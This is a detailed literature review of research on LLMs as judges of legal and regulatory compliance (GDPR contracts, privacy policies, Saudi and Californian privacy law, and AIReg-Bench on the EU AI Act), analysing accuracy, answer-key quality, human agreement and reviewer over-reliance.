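Kong, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *Process improvement for traceability*, also report that analysts often make wrong decisions about a tool's links and lower the quality of the final table. An earlier study of activity logs had associated errors with taking unusually long over a link and with reversing a decision, but it had too few participants for statistical significance. The association also doesn't show that hurrying would help, because people probably hesitate most over the links that are hardest to judge.

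Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, tried to discourage both habits with pop-up warnings. Nine students who saw the warnings averaged 96% recall and 16% precision, compared with 78% and 8% for five who did not. The groups started out the same size, but more students without warnings failed to finish. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Everyone started from the same table and the group with warnings ended with higher recall, yet the paper reports that the group without warnings gained more true links.

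Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten practitioners for *Vetting automatically generated trace links* about what information reviewers need. The practitioners wanted information about the linked texts, the project's rules for linking, and the algorithm that proposed the link. In an experiment with 33 people, the content of the two linked texts was more useful than information about their context.

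### Reviewing an LLM's verdicts

Little research has examined how an LLM's verdicts and reasons affect legal reviewers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds only a few academic studies of legal AI tools, and they measure different tasks.

Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, studied a similar task outside law. People with software engineering backgrounds judged whether software requirements met nine quality criteria from the standard ISO 29148, such as being unambiguous. They judged first on their own, then again while seeing the verdicts and reasons of Llama 2, an older open model. Agreement between the human majority and the model (measured by kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.75 for a stopwatch app and from 0.05 to 0.22 for a smart-home system.

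Lubos and colleagues suggest that the model helped people correct their judgments. Their data can't show whether it did, because the only answer key was the participants' own majority vote. But one result suggests that people deferred to the model. Before seeing its verdicts, the majority found three flaws in the stopwatch requirements that the model missed. The model also missed about a quarter of the flaws that the majority found in the smart-home requirements. After seeing the verdicts, the majority no longer reported any flaw that the model had missed. In the second round, people were asked whether they agreed with the model, which may have encouraged them to say yes. They also rated most of the model's reasons as plausible, including those for the smart-home system.

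*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule by default for the company that sued, but it must first check that the company's filings meet a list of legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, according to the researchers' key.

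The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case to check seven requirements. One group had the filings and a checklist. The other group also saw GPT-4.1's verdicts with reasons and quotations. The model first picks out relevant quotations, an ordinary program discards any it can't find in the filings, and the model then writes its verdict. The answer key was the majority view of three other trained law students, who sometimes disagreed, with kappa between 0.50 and 0.77 on the five requirements where it could be calculated.

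The assisted students were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others, and they spent 26% less time on each requirement. The analysis covers 204 case reviews per group. At 12 cases per student, that is 17 students per group, so the comparison appears to include only about half of the participants.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false fails. The published rates imply that these fell from about 145 to about 75, while false passes fell from 22 to 14 out of 89 unmet requirements. Six of the eight avoided false passes concerned one requirement, that the company must not request more than its original complaint did. The assisted group missed one more defect involving the debtor's address than the unassisted group did. The website recorded unanswered questions as "satisfied" when time ran out, which may have produced extra false passes in the slower, unassisted group.

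GPT-4.1 alone was right about 93% of the time, so a student who copied its verdicts would have done almost as well as the assisted group. Worledge and colleagues report that the assisted students caught most of the model's mistakes. Since the students still made only slightly fewer errors than the model, they must also have overruled a fair number of its correct verdicts.

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for three requirements, all of which involve finding a date, an amount or an address in case files that average 55 pages. Checking a quoted date is much quicker than searching for it. A reviewer deciding whether "where appropriate" is an acceptable condition might benefit less, because finding the words is easier than judging them.

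### Do written reasons help?

*Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) discusses LLM judges of privacy policies and warns that convincing reasons for wrong verdicts could make people trust those verdicts more. Neither Lubos and colleagues nor Worledge and colleagues separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict, so evidence on the effect of reasons alone has to come from other tasks.

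In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered obscure factual questions with an LLM's help. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the LLM's correct answers from 67% to 78%, but also with its wrong answers, from 78% to 83%. Source links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers to 68%. With both an explanation and links, it was 77%, so the explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, which is a reason to show the quotation on the screen, as Worledge and colleagues did.

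Another option is to show people reasons for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. With the answer alone, people accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. An argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against it, the figures were 68% and 47%. Each group had only 25 people, and the gain in overall accuracy was small. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but not overall. In their second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

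The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from a model that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5% and corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw its reasons scored 72.5% and corrected 47.5%. On visual puzzles, however, explanations increased people's confidence but not their accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also found that LLM-written analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

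Written reasons can therefore improve review as well as raise trust. They probably help most when readers can check the reasoning themselves, as with a logic question, where everything they need is on the page. Checking one clause against one requirement is similar. But if a model reports that a 60-page policy never mentions outside evaluators, there is no quotation to check, so the reviewer has to search the policy or trust the model's report.

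## Data protection contracts and privacy policies checked against the law

Data protection law specifies what certain documents must contain, so researchers can use these documents to test whether a program can distinguish text that meets a requirement from text that only covers the same subject.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, an organization needs a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. If a university pays an accounting office to run its payroll, the university is the *controller*, because it decides what the data is for, and the accounting office is the *processor*. Their contract, a *data processing agreement*, must state how long the processing lasts and what kinds of data it covers. It must also commit the processor to duties such as keeping the data secure and returning or deleting it when the work ends. A privacy policy tells people what an organization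 does with their data and what rights they have. Articles 13 and 14 set out what it must cover.

### Comparing contracts part by part

*NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (Amaral, Azeem and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that checks these contracts, built before LLMs were an obvious choice for the job. The researchers worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters to turn Article 28 and the articles it refers to into 45 requirements, of which 26 are mandatory and 19 are good practice.

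The program relies on *semantic frames*, which record who does what, to what, and under what restrictions. For example, one requirement is that the processor must process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. Its frame has four parts:

- action: process
- actor: the processor
- object: personal data
- constraint: only on documented instructions from the controller

The researchers wrote such frames by hand for the 36 requirements about rights and duties. The other nine require facts such as the duration, whose wording differs in every contract, so the program checks those another way. The program uses grammar rules to find the main verb in each sentence of a contract and label the phrases attached to it. It then adds related words, so that "engage" can match "hire", and counts how many parts of the requirement's frame have a counterpart in the sentence. The user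 gets this score and a list of what is missing.

Amaral and colleagues collected 54 real contracts, used 24 to develop the program and kept 30 for testing. Three law students with half a day of training made the answer key for the 30 by marking the requirements that each sentence satisfied. On five of these contracts, agreement between the students (average pairwise kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.82, depending on the category of requirement. There is no agreement figure for the other 25.

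With 30 contracts and 45 requirements, there were 1,350 verdicts:

| | Key: violated | Key: satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Program: violated | 618 | 76 (false fails) |
| Program: satisfied | 132 (false passes) | 524 |

The paper's precision and recall describe how well the program finds violations, not how well it finds satisfied requirements:

precision = 618 / (618 + 76) = 89.1%

recall = 618 / (618 + 132) = 82.4%

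accuracy = (618 + 524) / 1,350 = 84.6%

Someone who relies on the passes needs a different number. The program passed 656 requirements, and 132 of those passes, or 20%, were false.

The optional requirements also inflate the recall. Seven of them, all about the controller's own obligations, appear in hardly any contract, and the answer key marks 206 of the 210 verdicts on them as "violated". The program found 205 of these, a third of all the violations it found, but a program that always answered "violated" would have found them too. On the 26 mandatory requirements, the program found 221 of 315 violations, or 70%. It missed 8 of the 12 contracts that failed to require the controller's approval before the processor brings in a subcontractor.

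Amaral and colleagues prefer precision to recall, whereas the researchers who traced software requirements to the GDPR preferred recall. Amaral and colleagues reason that a lawyer can quickly check a pass, because the program identifies the sentence it relied on, but a wrongly reported violation forces the lawyer to search the whole contract for a clause that meets the requirement. This is a good argument as long as somebody checks the passes. By their estimate, checking only the weakest matches (about 12 sentences in a contract of 200) would raise recall from 82.4% to 93.9%. But that estimate assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes, and the students who vetted trace links made many.

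About half of the false fails, 39 of 76, happened because the program split lists into separate sentences. If "Processor shall:" is on one line and "impose the same obligations on the engaged subprocessors" is on the next, neither line satisfies the requirement alone. Another 22 occurred in contracts that use other names for the parties, such as "data importer" and "data exporter". Long, convoluted sentences caused the remaining 15.

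Later researchers tried training language models on the labeled sentences, but some requirements are too rare for that. Seven of the eight requirements on the controller's obligations each appear in only one or two of the 54 contracts. Hassani and colleagues point out that *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (2023), which took this approach, leaves out whole categories of requirements, probably for lack of examples. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) uses the same contract data and covers only 20 of the 45 requirements.

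### Three clauses that a sentence-by-sentence program gets wrong

Hassani and colleagues collected examples of clauses that these older methods fail on. One is the opening of a payroll contract, which names Sefer University as the controller and Levico Accounting GmbH as the processor. It satisfies the two requirements to identify the controller and the processor, but Amaral and colleagues calculated that its cosine similarities to them were only 0.02 and 0.14. The clause shares almost no wording with the requirements because it supplies the information that they only describe.

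Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a clause that satisfies a requirement can get the same score as one that does not. In the same contract, a clause about written agreements with subcontractors scores 0.52 against the requirement that the controller must approve subcontractors in advance, which it does not satisfy. A wordy clause about security also scores 0.52 against two requirements, and it satisfies both.

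In a second example, a rule requires a data breach notification to include at least the nature of the breach, the contact details of the data protection officer, the likely consequences, and the measures taken in response. The contract clause covers only the first of these. A classifier limited to "satisfied" or "not satisfied" must either pass the clause wrongly or fail it without showing that it meets part of the rule. An LLM can generate an explanation of which element the clause covers and which it omits.

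Partial satisfaction is also hard to see in a similarity score. The payroll contract's clause on reporting data breaches scores 0.82 against the requirement to help the controller notify the regulator and 0.79 against the requirement to help it inform the people affected. The clause mentions neither the regulator nor those people, so it only partly satisfies both requirements. It still scores far higher than the security clause, which fully satisfies its two requirements.

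Amaral and colleagues divided long rules into simple ones. This helps because each part gets its own verdict, and the four parts of the breach rule can be in different clauses. But someone still has to decide whether a contract that meets three of the four parts is "partly compliant" or non-compliant, and the law may not allow a middle grade.

The third example is a sentence that depends on the one before it: "These measures include specific access profiles, video surveillance, intruder alarm systems", and so on. Only the previous sentence shows that the measures protect buildings, and that the buildings "may be further protected" depending on their security classification. Context can count against a contract as well as for it. Here, the list of alarms and cameras looks like a firm security commitment on its own, but the previous sentence makes it conditional.

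### What a paragraph of context adds

Hassani and colleagues then tested how much context helps LLMs. They gave the model a list of 46 rules for contracts and asked which one, if any, a passage satisfies. In one version the model got a single sentence, and in the other it got the sentence with its whole paragraph.

| Model | Accuracy, sentence alone | Accuracy, with paragraph | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
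| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 63% | 33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33% | 69% | 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41% | 81% | 40 |

One test sentence is "Ordinary contact information on relevant employees from the Data Controller." When GPT-4 Turbo was given only this sentence, it answered that no rule applied and that it would need the rest of the contract to decide. In the contract, the sentence is in a paragraph headed "Personal Data", which starts by introducing a list of the types of data that the processor handles. With that context in the prompt, the model correctly matched the sentence to the rule that a contract must state the types of data.

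The evidence for an improvement is convincing because all three models gained a similar amount, but their actual scores are harder to interpret. In Amaral and colleagues' collection, about three quarters of the sentences satisfy no requirement. If Hassani and colleagues' test passages had a similar mix, a program that always answered "none" would score about 75%, well above every sentence-only score and close to GPT-4 Turbo's best. Hassani and colleagues call their results preliminary and put off publishing more detailed scores until they had tested on a balanced set of labels.

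Part of the gain also comes from how the test is set up. People who label a contract normally have the whole document in front of them, so a model given one isolated sentence has to reproduce their judgments with less information. *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models* (Hassani, 2024) lists labeling whole paragraphs as future work, so the existing labels are for sentences.

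A paragraph is still too short for some questions. A contract may define "personal data" on page 1 and use the term on page 9, or refer to an appendix for the security measures. The three models in the table are old, and current ones can take in a complete contract. Hassani and colleagues warn that too much text can bury the relevant detail, but they did not compare a paragraph with a whole contract, and they leave open how much context is best.

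### Older tools and LLMs on ten privacy policies

Programs for checking privacy policies developed similarly. According to Hassani and colleagues, an earlier system by Amaral's group extracted labeled pieces of information from a policy and applied rules to them, and other groups built similar tools.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares six traditional tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test set is almost 53,000 words of privacy policies from ten popular free Android apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp, Temu and Cash App. Each LLM got the full policy with one of two prompts. The simple prompt describes only the task and the output format, as a user with little expertise might. The detailed prompt adds definitions and the relevant legal criteria.

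Two of the tools check policies against the GDPR. AutoCompliance, a classifier trained on labeled sentences, covers Article 13. PolicyChecker covers Articles 13 and 14, using hand-written rules and an analysis of who does what, much like the semantic frames for contracts. It separates disclosures that every policy needs from those required only in certain circumstances, such as identifying who receives data if the company shares it. The table gives F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally.

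| Judge | AutoCompliance's task | PolicyChecker's task |
|---|---|---|
| The older tool | 48% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2, simple prompt | 94% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 90% | 90% |

With either prompt, the LLMs did far better than the tool on AutoCompliance's task. The tool's accuracy was 78%, but its precision and recall imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 75% of the time.

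PolicyChecker's task shows what the criteria contribute. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older tool with the simple prompt and gained 29 points with the detailed one. A model can probably work out for itself what "does the policy cover Article 13?" means, but it needs instructions about which disclosures depend on which circumstances. (The accuracy, precision and recall that Aryal and colleagues report for this task cannot all come from one pooled set of counts, so they presumably averaged some of them in different ways. A difference of a few points here means little.)

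Aryal and colleagues made the answer keys for both tasks themselves and report no agreement figure for them. For two other tasks, two of the researchers checked the tools' and models' output by hand. The two agreed on 90% of the supposed contradictions within policies and on 89% of the terms that conflicted with California's privacy law.

The LLMs did much worse at finding contradictions. PolicyLint, an older tool, reported five, all wrong. The LLMs reported between 19 and 44 for each combination of model and prompt, and at most 26% of these were real. Of the 18 genuine contradictions, 15 were found by only one combination, so a single run would have missed most of them. This matters for compliance checks because a policy can grant a right in one section and restrict it in another.

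In another test, Aryal and colleagues compared the LLMs' labels with those experts had given OPP-115, a public set of policies. Gemini with the simple prompt reached an F1 of 85% for passages about sharing data with others and 74% for passages about collecting it. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for both kinds of passage. Aryal and colleagues conclude that Gemini is comparable to an additional human annotator. They may be right, but these scores don't establish it, because F1, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance agreement.

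Between 92% and 98% of the sentences the models cited as evidence of contradictions matched the policy exactly or almost exactly. Most of the rest were shortened or merged, not invented. A reviewer can therefore usually find the passage behind a verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

### Errors in the human answer key

Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, checked the cases where the model and the answer key disagreed, whereas most studies count such disagreements against the model. They studied 100 shopping websites that operate in Saudi Arabia, where a data protection law came fully into force in 2024. Nine of the sites had no privacy policy. For the other 91, two researchers and GPT-5 judged whether the policy tells people four things: how long the site keeps their data, that they can have it deleted, that they can get a copy, and how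 to complain.

The two researchers coded most of the sites separately and then discussed every difference until they agreed. GPT-5 got the text of each policy, in Arabic or English, and answered each question once.

| Question | Researchers' kappa with each other | GPT-5's accuracy | GPT-5's kappa with the final key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | 0.71 | 98% | 0.96 |
| Right to deletion | 0.72 | 95% | 0.90 |
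| Right to a copy | 0.67 | 58% | 0.31 |
| Way to complain | 0.73 | 81% | 0.64 |

GPT-5's kappa is higher than the researchers' on two questions and lower on the other two, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers' kappa measures agreement between two first attempts, each with its own slips, while GPT-5's measures agreement with a key that the researchers had already corrected through discussion.

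Alashwali and Alhuzali disagreed with GPT-5 on 66 of the 364 answers. They attribute four of these disagreements to their own mistakes and two to clear mistakes by the model. In the other 60, they and GPT-5 applied different standards, and GPT-5 was stricter in 40 and more lenient in 20.

The human mistakes are the kind that tired readers make. The researchers overlooked one statement in a policy of 5,930 words and another on a page with its text inside 26 fold-out menus. They also missed a condition when they recorded that one site's policy gave a right to deletion. The site let people have their details removed if they disagreed with changes to the policy. GPT-5 answered that the policy stated no general right to deletion, and the researchers accepted its answer and corrected the key.

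Correcting the key this way is sensible, but it can only raise the model's score. Alashwali and Alhuzali re-examined the answers where they and GPT-5 differed, but not the 298 where they agreed, so any mistake they shared with the model is still in the key. The correction raised overall accuracy only from 82% to 83%, but the effect could be much larger in a study with a less carefully prepared key.

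GPT-5's two clear mistakes came from text outside the policy. It treated contact details in the web page's footer as a way to complain about the use of personal data.

One phrase accounts for almost all of the poor score on the right to a copy. The question, following the Saudi rules, asks about a copy "in a readable and clear format". The researchers accepted any policy that offered a copy, but GPT-5 rejected 31 of those policies because they did not mention the format. If these 31 count as agreement, its accuracy on this question rises from 58% to 92%. The model was not clearly wrong, since the phrase is in the rule and a strict lawyer might insist on it. The researchers deliberately chose a more generous reading but did not mention it in the prompt.

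Several of the lenient answers are more worrying. In six cases, GPT-5 treated a right of "access" or "portability" as a right to a copy. Saudi law treats access and copies as separate rights, but the model seems to have applied the better-known GDPR, under which access includes a copy. In three more cases, all from one policy, GPT-5 gave partial credit for retention, deletion and copies because the headings contained the right words, even though there was no text under them.

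### Nearly a thousand websites

*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) used an LLM to check the privacy policies of 998 websites against California's privacy law. The model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a policy disclosed a right to delete data, and graded completeness, usability and accuracy from 0 to 3. A specialist in California privacy law reviewed how the questions corresponded to the statute.

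To check the models' answers, the researchers labeled 100 randomly chosen policies by hand. GPT-4o matched their labels 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 92% and GPT-3.5 91%. They chose GPT-4o for the study partly because of this result, so the 97% may slightly overstate its accuracy. Some questions are also easy to answer correctly without reading the policy. Judging by the study's results, about 80% of the sites disclose a right to delete data, so a program that always answered "yes" to that question would match about 80% of the labels.

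*PrivAudit* reports a kappa of 0.74 for agreement among the three LLMs on 200 policies, but gives no figure for how well two people agree on these labels. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this kappa can't substitute for a human baseline.

An error rate of 3% matters less for a survey than for a verdict on one company. Dawoud and colleagues compared sites subject to the law with sites that are not. To see whether errors could have produced the differences, they randomly changed 5% of the answers and repeated this 1,000 times. Nine of the ten differences they tested held up almost every time. This test would not detect a problem if the model made more mistakes on one group of sites than on the other. When a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a single policy, with a 97% chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 74% chance of getting all ten right,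 if the errors are independent.

The study also compared websites' behavior with their policies. Some browsers can send a signal called Global Privacy Control, which tells a website not to sell or share the visitor's data, and the law requires the companies it covers to honor the signal. Among covered sites whose policies claim to do so, 39% set just as many advertising cookies with the signal as without it. The researchers note that this does not prove a violation, but even a perfect reading of these policies would not have revealed the discrepancy.

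### Mentioning a right and explaining it

Most of the high scores for privacy policies come from questions about whether a policy mentions something. These questions are easier because one passage can be enough to answer them. If a policy contains the sentence "you can ask us to delete your data", a second reader will probably agree that it mentions deletion.

To decide whether the disclosure is adequate, a judge has to break the requirement into parts, find each one in the policy, and check that no other passage contradicts or weakens it. The parts may be in different sections. Where the law uses words like "clear" or "reasonable", the judge also has to decide how much is enough, which experts can disagree about. A judge that misses one part of the requirement can pass an inadequate disclosure, even if everything it did find is correct.

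The Saudi study shows that far more policies may mention a right than meet the legal requirement for it. Alashwali and Alhuzali found that 51 of the 91 policies mention some right to have data deleted. They also checked for details that the law, its regulations and an official guideline call for. Of the 51 policies, 15 do not explain how to make a request, and 42 give no time frame for a response. If the time frame is part of the requirement, a judge that passed every policy mentioning the right would pass 51, at least 42 of them wrongly. The researchers coded these details themselves and did not test GPT-5 on them, so its 95% accuracy on deletion applies only to judging whether a policy mentions the right.

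In Aryal and colleagues' comparison, AutoCompliance missed a borderline case. A policy mentioned in passing that the company takes steps to verify people's identity "before granting you access to your personal information". The LLMs treated this as a disclosure of the right of access, and the researchers counted that as correct. The sentence implies that access is possible, but a reader who didn't already know about the right might not realize they had it.

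People also agree well on whether a policy mentions something. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of privacy policies around the introduction of Switzerland's new privacy law in 2023, reports alphas between 0.84 and 0.93 for whether a policy discloses rights such as erasure or complaint to an authority. The annotators were a lawyer, a law student and a privacy engineer. Agreement was high partly because the researchers chose obligations that are reasonably objective to annotate and left out the harder question of adequacy. They concede that their procedure "cannot estimate disclosure quality". None of these studies of privacy policies measures how well people agree on adequacy, so they provide no human baseline for a model's score on it.

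For some contract terms, mentioning a requirement comes closer to meeting it. If a contract repeats the GDPR's rule that the processor may act only on documented instructions, the processor is bound by that rule, so copying the law's wording meets most of the requirement. A privacy policy is supposed to inform people, and repeating the law may not do that. All 42 Saudi policies that address retention give a criterion, such as keeping data "as long as necessary", but only eight also give a period in days, months or years. The Saudi rules accept a criterion, so a judge is right to pass the other 34 on this point, although customers still can't tell from those policies when their data will be deleted.

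## AIReg-Bench: judging AI documentation against the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* measures how much people agree on whether a text is adequate, which the privacy policy studies do not. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere asked people with legal training to read excerpts from the technical documentation of AI systems and judge how likely each system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. They then asked ten LLMs the same question.

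The Act's most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide which emergency calls come first. Providers have to assess such a system before they put it on the EU market. By the estimates that the researchers cite, an assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. The benchmark covers five articles:

- Article 9, on managing risks
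- Article 10, on data and how the provider governs it
- Article 12, on record keeping
- Article 14, on human oversight
- Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

### 120 excerpts about systems that don't exist

Companies publish almost no documentation of this kind, and paying experts to write it would have been too expensive, so the researchers generated it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in three steps. The model first described fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including traffic safety, exam proctoring, hiring and credit scoring. Then, for one system and one article, it proposed specific ways the system could breach the article. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of documentation for a system with such a breach, in the style of the provider's staff.

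The prompts included instructions to make breaches subtle and to present facts without commenting on whether the system complies. Shorter prompts had produced breaches that were far too obvious. For a third of the 120 excerpts, the model was told to describe a compliant system.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student graded the excerpts. They attended a training session and were told to study the Act for an hour and spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Three of the six graded each excerpt from 1 ("very low probability of compliance") to 5 ("very high probability of compliance") and gave reasons. They also graded how plausible the documentation was, and 77% of those grades were 4 or 5.

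AIReg-Bench uses the median of the three experts' compliance grades for each excerpt as its answer key, whether or not GPT-4.1 mini was told to include a breach. The grades don't always match the instructions. The 40 excerpts about compliant systems received 120 grades, but the experts gave 154 grades of 4 or 5 overall, so at least 34 high grades went to excerpts that were supposed to describe a breach. GPT-4.1 mini may have failed to write the breach into the text, or the experts may have missed it or decided that it wasn't a breach.

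### Where the experts disagreed

One of the invented systems is SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts hazards on city roads. It is meant to breach Article 10 because its training data come mostly from wealthy central districts, so it underestimates danger elsewhere. In the excerpt, the provider discloses that outlying neighborhoods have about 35% of the road network but supply less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the predicted risk for incidents there was 17% lower on average. The provider reweighted the data, tried synthetic data without success, and added warnings to the system's documentation.

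The experts gave this excerpt a 2, a 3 and a 3. The first found the provider's justifications mostly unreasonable, but did not give a 1 because Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements. The second gave the provider credit for admitting the bias, and noted that the excerpt doesn't describe what the countermeasures achieved. The third listed five things the provider had documented correctly, but concluded that warning users was not enough and that the system "does not fully comply".

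The third expert's reasoning shows a weakness in the scale. The grades are supposed to be probabilities, so an expert who is sure that a system falls short should give it a 1. This expert apparently used 3 to mean partial compliance. A 3 can therefore mean that an expert was unsure, or that they were quite sure the provider had partly complied. Each grade also covers a whole article with many separate duties, so the experts had to decide how to weigh one serious failure against several duties done well.

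Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, also gave SafeRoute a 3. Its stated reason was that the provider had identified and measured the bias thoroughly but had not resolved it. A judge needs to distinguish in this way between text that addresses a requirement and text that meets it, although this is a single example that the researchers selected.

Over all 120 excerpts, the experts' alpha was 0.651, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15. The largest disagreement on a single excerpt was over a credit-scoring system judged under Article 9, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the system passes in the answer key, and a model that agreed with the first expert would be off by four points.

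Two of the six annotators account for much of the disagreement. One had a bias of −0.917, presumably measured against colleagues who graded the same excerpts, and the other had a bias of +0.600. In other words, one was nearly a full grade stricter than the rest and the other more than half a grade more lenient. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, which removes almost two fifths of the measured disagreement. (Dropping the two most unusual people from any panel would raise its alpha somewhat.)

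The researchers kept both annotators to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results. This seems right to me legally as well as statistically, because no court has interpreted these articles yet and a strict reading may turn out to be correct.

Experts can also disagree about which of the Act's rules apply. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, all five experts classified a hiring tool as high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule that determined the tool's risk level.

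### Ten models against the median expert

Each LLM received the system description, the full text of the article, the excerpt, and nearly the same instructions as the experts. Unlike the experts, the models could not look things up. The table compares each model's grades with the experts' median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Same grade | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
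| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
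| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one grade of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 did about as well, with a slightly smaller average error (0.450 grades against 0.458). The four OpenAI models did not consistently favor the excerpts, although OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote them all. Two graded too high on average and two graded too low.

The researchers also tested two smaller models that other developers had trained specifically on legal text. The better of them, Saul-54B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.596, below every model in the table.

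### Lenient judges and strict judges

Rank correlation measures only whether two judges put the excerpts in the same order, from least to most compliant. If one judge graded every excerpt one level higher, the rank correlation would stay the same, but many failing systems would pass.

Models with nearly the same rank correlation can err in different directions. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have correlations of 0.842 and 0.838, but GPT-4o gave 43% of its grades too high and only 5% too low, while GPT-5 errs more often on the strict side. The difference is clearer between Grok 3 mini and o3, whose correlations are 0.810 and 0.809. Grok 3 mini graded 43% of the excerpts too high, while o3 graded 41% too low. A company that compared these two on rank correlation alone would not learn that Grok 3 mini tends to approve doubtful systems and o3 tends to reject good ones.

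The cost of leniency is clearest for o3 mini. The researchers also scored the models on a simple verdict, in which a 4 or 5 counts as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant. On this test o3 mini had an F1 of 0.736:

F1 = 2 × right passes / (2 × right passes + false passes + false fails)

The model graded only two excerpts too low, so it has at most two false fails. False passes must therefore account for almost all of the gap between its F1 of 0.736 and a perfect score, which means they make up about 40% of the excerpts it passed.

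Scoring only pass or fail also changes which models rank highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest F1, 0.913, although it matched the experts' exact grade only 42% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 tie at 0.903. A strict model's kappa falls when it gives a 1 to a system that the experts gave a 3, but its verdict still matches theirs because both grades fail. Kappa is therefore a poor guide for someone who only needs to know whether a document passes.

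Adding a second model does little to protect against a lenient first one. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini have a weighted kappa of 0.92 with each other, far higher than either has with the experts. A company that used Grok 3 mini to double-check GPT-4o would usually get the same lenient answer.

In principle, consistent leniency is easier to correct than random error. GPT-4o ranks the excerpts about as well as GPT-5, so raising its pass mark from 4 to 5 might remove many of its false passes. The company would need expert grades to set the new mark, and might have to set it again with every model update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which collected more than 100,000 LLM grades of student essays, found that severity changed in all five comparisons between versions of a model, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Essays are very different from AI Act documentation, but there is no obvious reason for severity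 to be more stable on legal documents.

Human judges also vary in leniency. On average, o3 mini graded 0.74 above the median expert. The most lenient annotator's bias was 0.60, though probably measured against a different reference. So o3 mini's leniency is not far outside the human range. But leniency in a popular model could affect everyone's cases, not just those handled by one lawyer.

### Asking for harshness and taking away the law

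The default prompt told the models that their grades should be "rigorous but fair". The researchers tried three changes with GPT-4o: dropping this sentence, asking instead for grades that were "harsh but fair", and removing the text of the article so that the model got only the article number.

They report the average error with its sign (the bias) and the average size of the error. The bias is the excess from grading too high minus the shortfall from grading too low, and the average size is the sum of the two. One can therefore recover each part:

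too high = (average size + bias) / 2

too low = (average size − bias) / 2

| Prompt | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Too high, grades per excerpt | Too low, grades per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.458 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| No instruction on tone | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.492 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
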